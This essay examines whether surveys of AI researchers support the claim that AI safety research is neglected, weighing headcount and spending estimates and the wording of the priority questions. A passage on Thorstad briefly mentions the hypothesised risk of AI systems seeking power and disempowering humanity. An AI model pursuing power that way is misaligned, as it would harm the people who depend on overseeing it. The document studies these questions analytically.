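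The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord brought the figures to a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. He was answering Oren Etzioni, who had called the fear of AI a fringe argument that people working in the field did not share. Ord called the 2016 survey "perhaps the best window" into what those people really believed. He cited the 70 percent who agreed with Russell's broad argument, the 48 percent who wanted safety research to have more priority (12 percent wanted less) and the median estimate of a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. He concluded that concern about AI was "not at all a fringe position". The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints the relevant pages.

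The figures support that conclusion, but Ord's summary is selective. It omits the 41 percent who wanted the priority of safety research to stay about the same, and it describes the respondents as leading researchers, although many were early in their careers. More importantly, Ord argued that the two camps really disagreed about whether a threat that looked decades away should be of concern now, but he left out the answers to a survey question close to this one. When asked about the value of working on Russell's problem today, most respondents ranked it below other work in AI.

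Later in the chapter, Ord wrote that "very few people" worked on the core issue of aligning AI with human values. He described both the field's opinions and the small size of the effort, but he did not cite the 48 percent of respondents who wanted more of this work as proof that it was neglected.

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), also written for 80,000 Hours, linked expert opinion more closely to the number of people working on the problem. Its first reason for working on AI risk was that many experts saw a non-negligible chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and its last was that the work was extremely neglected. Its summary of the evidence for neglect contrasted growing concern among experts with the "only around 300 people" who worked directly on the problem. The contrast suggests that people in the field were worried but had not acted on their concern.

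When AI Impacts announced in 2022 that support for safety research had risen, a reader named Munn concluded that such research was probably important if AI researchers believed it was, and that their support was probably necessary for the public to back it too. Munn thus treated the survey as evidence about the risk and as a sign that more resources could follow.

### The premises behind the argument

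None of these writers set out a formal argument from the surveys to neglect. Put together, their claims amount to this:

1. AI poses an important risk.
2. Researchers can make progress on reducing it.
3. Few people and little money go into this work.
4. The field itself wants more of it done.
5. An extra person or dollar would therefore do an unusual amount of good.

The surveys are direct evidence only that the field wanted more done on safety. They are evidence that the risk is important only to the extent that machine-learning researchers are good at forecasting the effects of their technology. The 2016 survey's only question about whether researchers can make progress was how hard Russell's problem was compared with other problems. Neither main survey measured how many people worked on safety or how much money they had.

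The argument also fails if its claim about importance is wrong, whatever the surveys show. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges this claim for the risk that AI systems will disempower humanity by seeking power. Concern about this risk relies on instrumental convergence, the general idea behind Russell's claim that capable systems will seek resources whatever their task. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of the idea establishes a version strong enough to support the concern. If he is right, a large part of the case for work on existential risk fails, however many researchers find the argument persuasive. The case for studying misuse, or accidents in systems that don't seek power, would not be affected.

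The formula has no term for researchers' views on priorities. The best reason to include those views in the argument is that they may be direct evidence for its conclusion. Conference authors see which subjects their colleagues study, hear which ones get funding and have some idea of what more work could achieve. When 68 percent of such respondents say that safety research should have more priority, they may be making the same judgement about extra resources that the formula is supposed to produce. But this holds only if they meant that resources would do more good in safety research than where they are now, and the wording of the priority question doesn't establish that.

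### How many people worked on safety

The claim that few people did this work needs its own evidence, and the best estimates are rough.

Hilton estimated that about 300 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, two thirds of them in technical research, by going through a database of organisations and guessing how many employees at each did such work. His 90 percent interval ran from about 100 to 1,500. In December 2022 he raised the estimate to 400 after combining three methods, which put the number of technical researchers alone at 196, 267 and 580. He described the change as a better estimate rather than a sign of growth.

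The most useful count of published safety papers comes from Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who wrote a 2022 guide to the machine-learning field for people interested in AI safety. Hendrycks had gone through the few thousand papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference by hand and judged about 2 percent of them to be related to safety, which would be a few dozen papers.

The newest headcount is in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' current career guide. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that many other risks from AI each have tens of people working on them.

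| Period | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Spending on developing AI safely | $3 million | Wiblin |
| 2017 | Spending on developing AI safely | $9 million | Wiblin |
| 2017 | People working directly on the problem | Fewer than 100 | Wiblin |
| 2020 | Spending on reducing the worst risks | About $50 million | Hilton |
| 2021 | Share of NeurIPS papers related to safety | About 2% | Hendrycks and Woodside |
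| August 2022 | People working directly on existential risk from AI | About 300 | Hilton |
| December 2022 | The same, with better methods | About 400 | Hilton |
| Current guide | People working on alignment and control | Around 1,000 | 80,000 Hours |

The definitions vary too much to calculate an exact growth rate. But even the top of Hilton's first range, 1,500 people, is small for a problem that many people considered a threat to humanity. Wiblin estimated that the world spent 26,000 times as much on biomedical research in 2017 as on AI safety, and over 100 times as much on speeding up the development of machine intelligence.

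Hilton made a similar comparison for 2020, but his arithmetic was wrong. He put annual spending on AI capabilities at between $1 billion and $340 billion, and wrote that even the lowest figure was about 100 times the $50 million spent on reducing risks, when it is 20 times as much. His middle guess, about £10 billion, is more than 200 times as much. It assumes that DeepMind, which spent about £1 billion in 2020, accounted for a tenth of the total. On any of these figures, far more was spent on capabilities than on reducing risks, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

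Wiblin wrote in 2017 that the field had "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers". If so, an extra donation would do less good than the spending figures suggest, and an extra qualified researcher would do more.

The headcounts and the surveys also defined AI safety differently. 80,000 Hours advises people to use the same definition of a problem when they judge its scale and its neglectedness, because otherwise the comparison is misleading. Hilton's count of 300 people included only those working directly on existential risk and left out most wider work on AI safety and ethics. The 2019 respondents answered a question about making systems robust, trustworthy and faithful to their operators, which many ordinary machine-learning researchers were already working on. The 68 percent result therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the field wanted more of the work those 300 people were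 doing. The 2016 definition is a closer match to Hilton's because it mentioned existential risk, but only as one of four examples.

### More than what, and instead of what

The priority question asked respondents to compare the priority they wanted with the current level, but did not specify that level. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted more than 30 percent of machine-learning research to be about safety. Hendrycks also said in the Alignment Newsletter that over a third of the field's researchers should work on it, and that people should take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. Starting from 2 percent of papers, reaching 30 percent would require a fifteenfold increase, while reaching 3 percent would require an increase of only half. People with either goal would answer "more" or "much more", and the survey did not define the difference between those two options.

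Respondents also had different ideas of how much safety research there already was. These four are invented:

| Respondent | Share of AI research they think is on safety | Share they want | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | More |
| B | 1% | 20% | Much more |
| C | 10% | 10% | About the same |
| D | 25% | 20% | Less |

Respondents B and D want the same amount of safety research but give opposite answers, because D counts most work on robustness and interpretability as safety. A wants the least of the four but answers "more", while C and D do not. The share who answered "more" is therefore a poor guide to how much safety research the field wanted. A survey team could fix this fairly easily by asking respondents what share of AI research they think is on safety and what share should be.

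The headcounts raise the same problem. After Hilton published his estimate of 400 people, a reader pointed out that nothing in the profile showed whether 80,000 Hours wanted 500 or 500,000 people. Another reader suggested that a few thousand might be the minimum, based on what similar problems had needed. The claim that "more" people should work on safety is true whether the field is slightly short of staff or has barely started.

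The priority question named no alternative to safety research. This affects the argument even more, because neglectedness is supposed to show that a researcher or a dollar would do more good on one problem than on another. The surveys also included no similar question about other areas, such as medical AI or energy-efficient computing. If 68 percent of researchers would have wanted more priority for those as well, the result for safety would show only that researchers favor more research in general. This is a real possibility, because the 2019 respondents rated nearly every issue on a list of 13 as important.

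Critics of effective altruism quoted in Scientific American objected that concern about existential risk distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. They could accept every percentage in the surveys and still deny that additional funding should go to reducing existential risk.

### Whether a supportive field would correct itself

Broad support can also count against the claim that safety is neglected. If most researchers want more safety work, they may soon start doing it, and funders may follow them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some problems will receive much more effort in the future than others, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today.

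For example, suppose that 100 people work on safety for the ten years before dangerous systems arrive, a total of 1,000 years of work. One more year of work adds 0.1 percent. If researchers who already support the work gradually join in and bring the total to 5,000 years, one more year adds 0.02 percent. Under logarithmic returns, that year would then be worth a fifth as much.

Wiblin's profile contains a partial reply. A solution might need a sequence of insights, in which case early work would be worth more than its share of the total because later researchers could build on it. He also thought early work could create the institutions and community needed to act later.

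A more general reply is that people may not work on what they want done. Hendrycks and Woodside explained that government agencies fund most academic research, and that doctoral students usually work on whatever their advisers have grants for. A third of the 2019 respondents were doctoral students, so many of them could have wanted more safety research without being free to do any. Hilton mentioned another bottleneck when a reader asked why so few people worked on a problem that effective altruists had promoted for years. He replied that the field had barely existed ten years earlier, so there were few senior people to train newcomers.

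Ord also discussed why researchers who saw a danger would build the technology anyway. If even a few don't believe in the risk, they can go ahead without the rest. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might still accept it if they expected to receive most of the benefits while everyone shared the danger. Government regulation can sometimes solve such problems, but states face the same temptations in dealing with one another. A survey that finds widespread concern can't show whether that concern outweighs these pressures.

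80,000 Hours gives "other people simply don't value it" as a particularly important reason a problem might be neglected. A survey in which most researchers want more safety research makes that explanation less likely for AI, at least among researchers. Someone who cites the survey to argue that safety was neglected must therefore attribute the neglect to something else, such as grants, careers or competition between companies. These causes are plausible, but the surveys did not measure them.

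Developments after 2016 give some support to both sides. Estimates of the number of people working on safety rose from fewer than 100 to around 1,000, so resources did increase. But the share of researchers answering "more" also rose, when it should have fallen if they had wanted a fixed amount of safety research. Hilton wrote in 2022 that the work was still hugely neglected outside effective altruism, whose members had probably started most of the safety organisations. On his account, the growth up to then came mostly from a movement that already considered the problem urgent, rather than from the wider field correcting itself.

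The answer probably also depends on the type of safety research. In the comments on Hilton's profile, a reader argued that interpretability and robustness make systems more useful, so ordinary AI companies would pursue both without encouragement from 80,000 Hours. The reader also worried that such research could increase the danger by leading companies to deploy powerful systems sooner. Arden Koehler, who edited the profile, agreed that such work could easily make things worse. But she expected people who were trying to make AI safer to succeed on the whole, and thought that doing nothing was unlikely to be best while capabilities were advancing quickly.

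If the reader was right about the companies, the argument that safety was neglected was weakest for the kind of research that the 2019 definition emphasised. It was stronger for research with little commercial value, such as work on risks from systems that did not yet exist. However, the survey that found 68 percent support had dropped existential risk from its examples.

### The dispute over the field's attitudes

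Hendrycks and Woodside's guide led to a disagreement about whether researchers' survey answers reflected their behavior. The guide described safety and value alignment as "generally toxic words" in machine learning. Researchers often derided discussion of superintelligence as science fiction, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought that safety researchers had made themselves unpopular by complaining a lot and producing little good work. Topics such as adversarial robustness and reliability were more respectable and were making the word "safety" more acceptable.

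This account relied mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience. The guide's justification was that nobody had surveyed experts on AI safety for a while. This left out the 2019 survey, whose safety results Zhang and colleagues had published the year before.

A reader thought the description conflicted with the 2016 survey and asked whether the survey had given a false impression, perhaps because respondents tend to agree with any statement put to them. Woodside replied that surveys don't always convey how people feel about a research area or the people in it. He also distinguished between asking whether an argument points at an important problem and asking whether the field should work on existential risk now. He noted that more than 60 percent of the same respondents had given Russell's problem a low rating as something to work on at the time, and that Hendrycks's experience of the field was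 more recent than the survey.

Woodside's point about the low ratings is a good answer to anyone who cites the 70 percent as proof of enthusiasm. It is a weaker answer to the 48 percent, because the priority question covered all safety research and explicitly compared its priority with the present level. Agreement bias is also unlikely to explain the 48 percent, since respondents chose from a balanced scale rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

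Woodside doubted that the old data were good evidence of what a new survey would find. AI Impacts ran one that summer and found more support for safety research and for work on Russell's problem. By then, Hendrycks's impression did not reliably indicate what researchers would say in confidence. It may still have been accurate about what they said to each other, since a student might tick "much more" on a confidential form but avoid the word "safety" in a job interview. A better test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, only one of them presented as safety research, and compare the scores.
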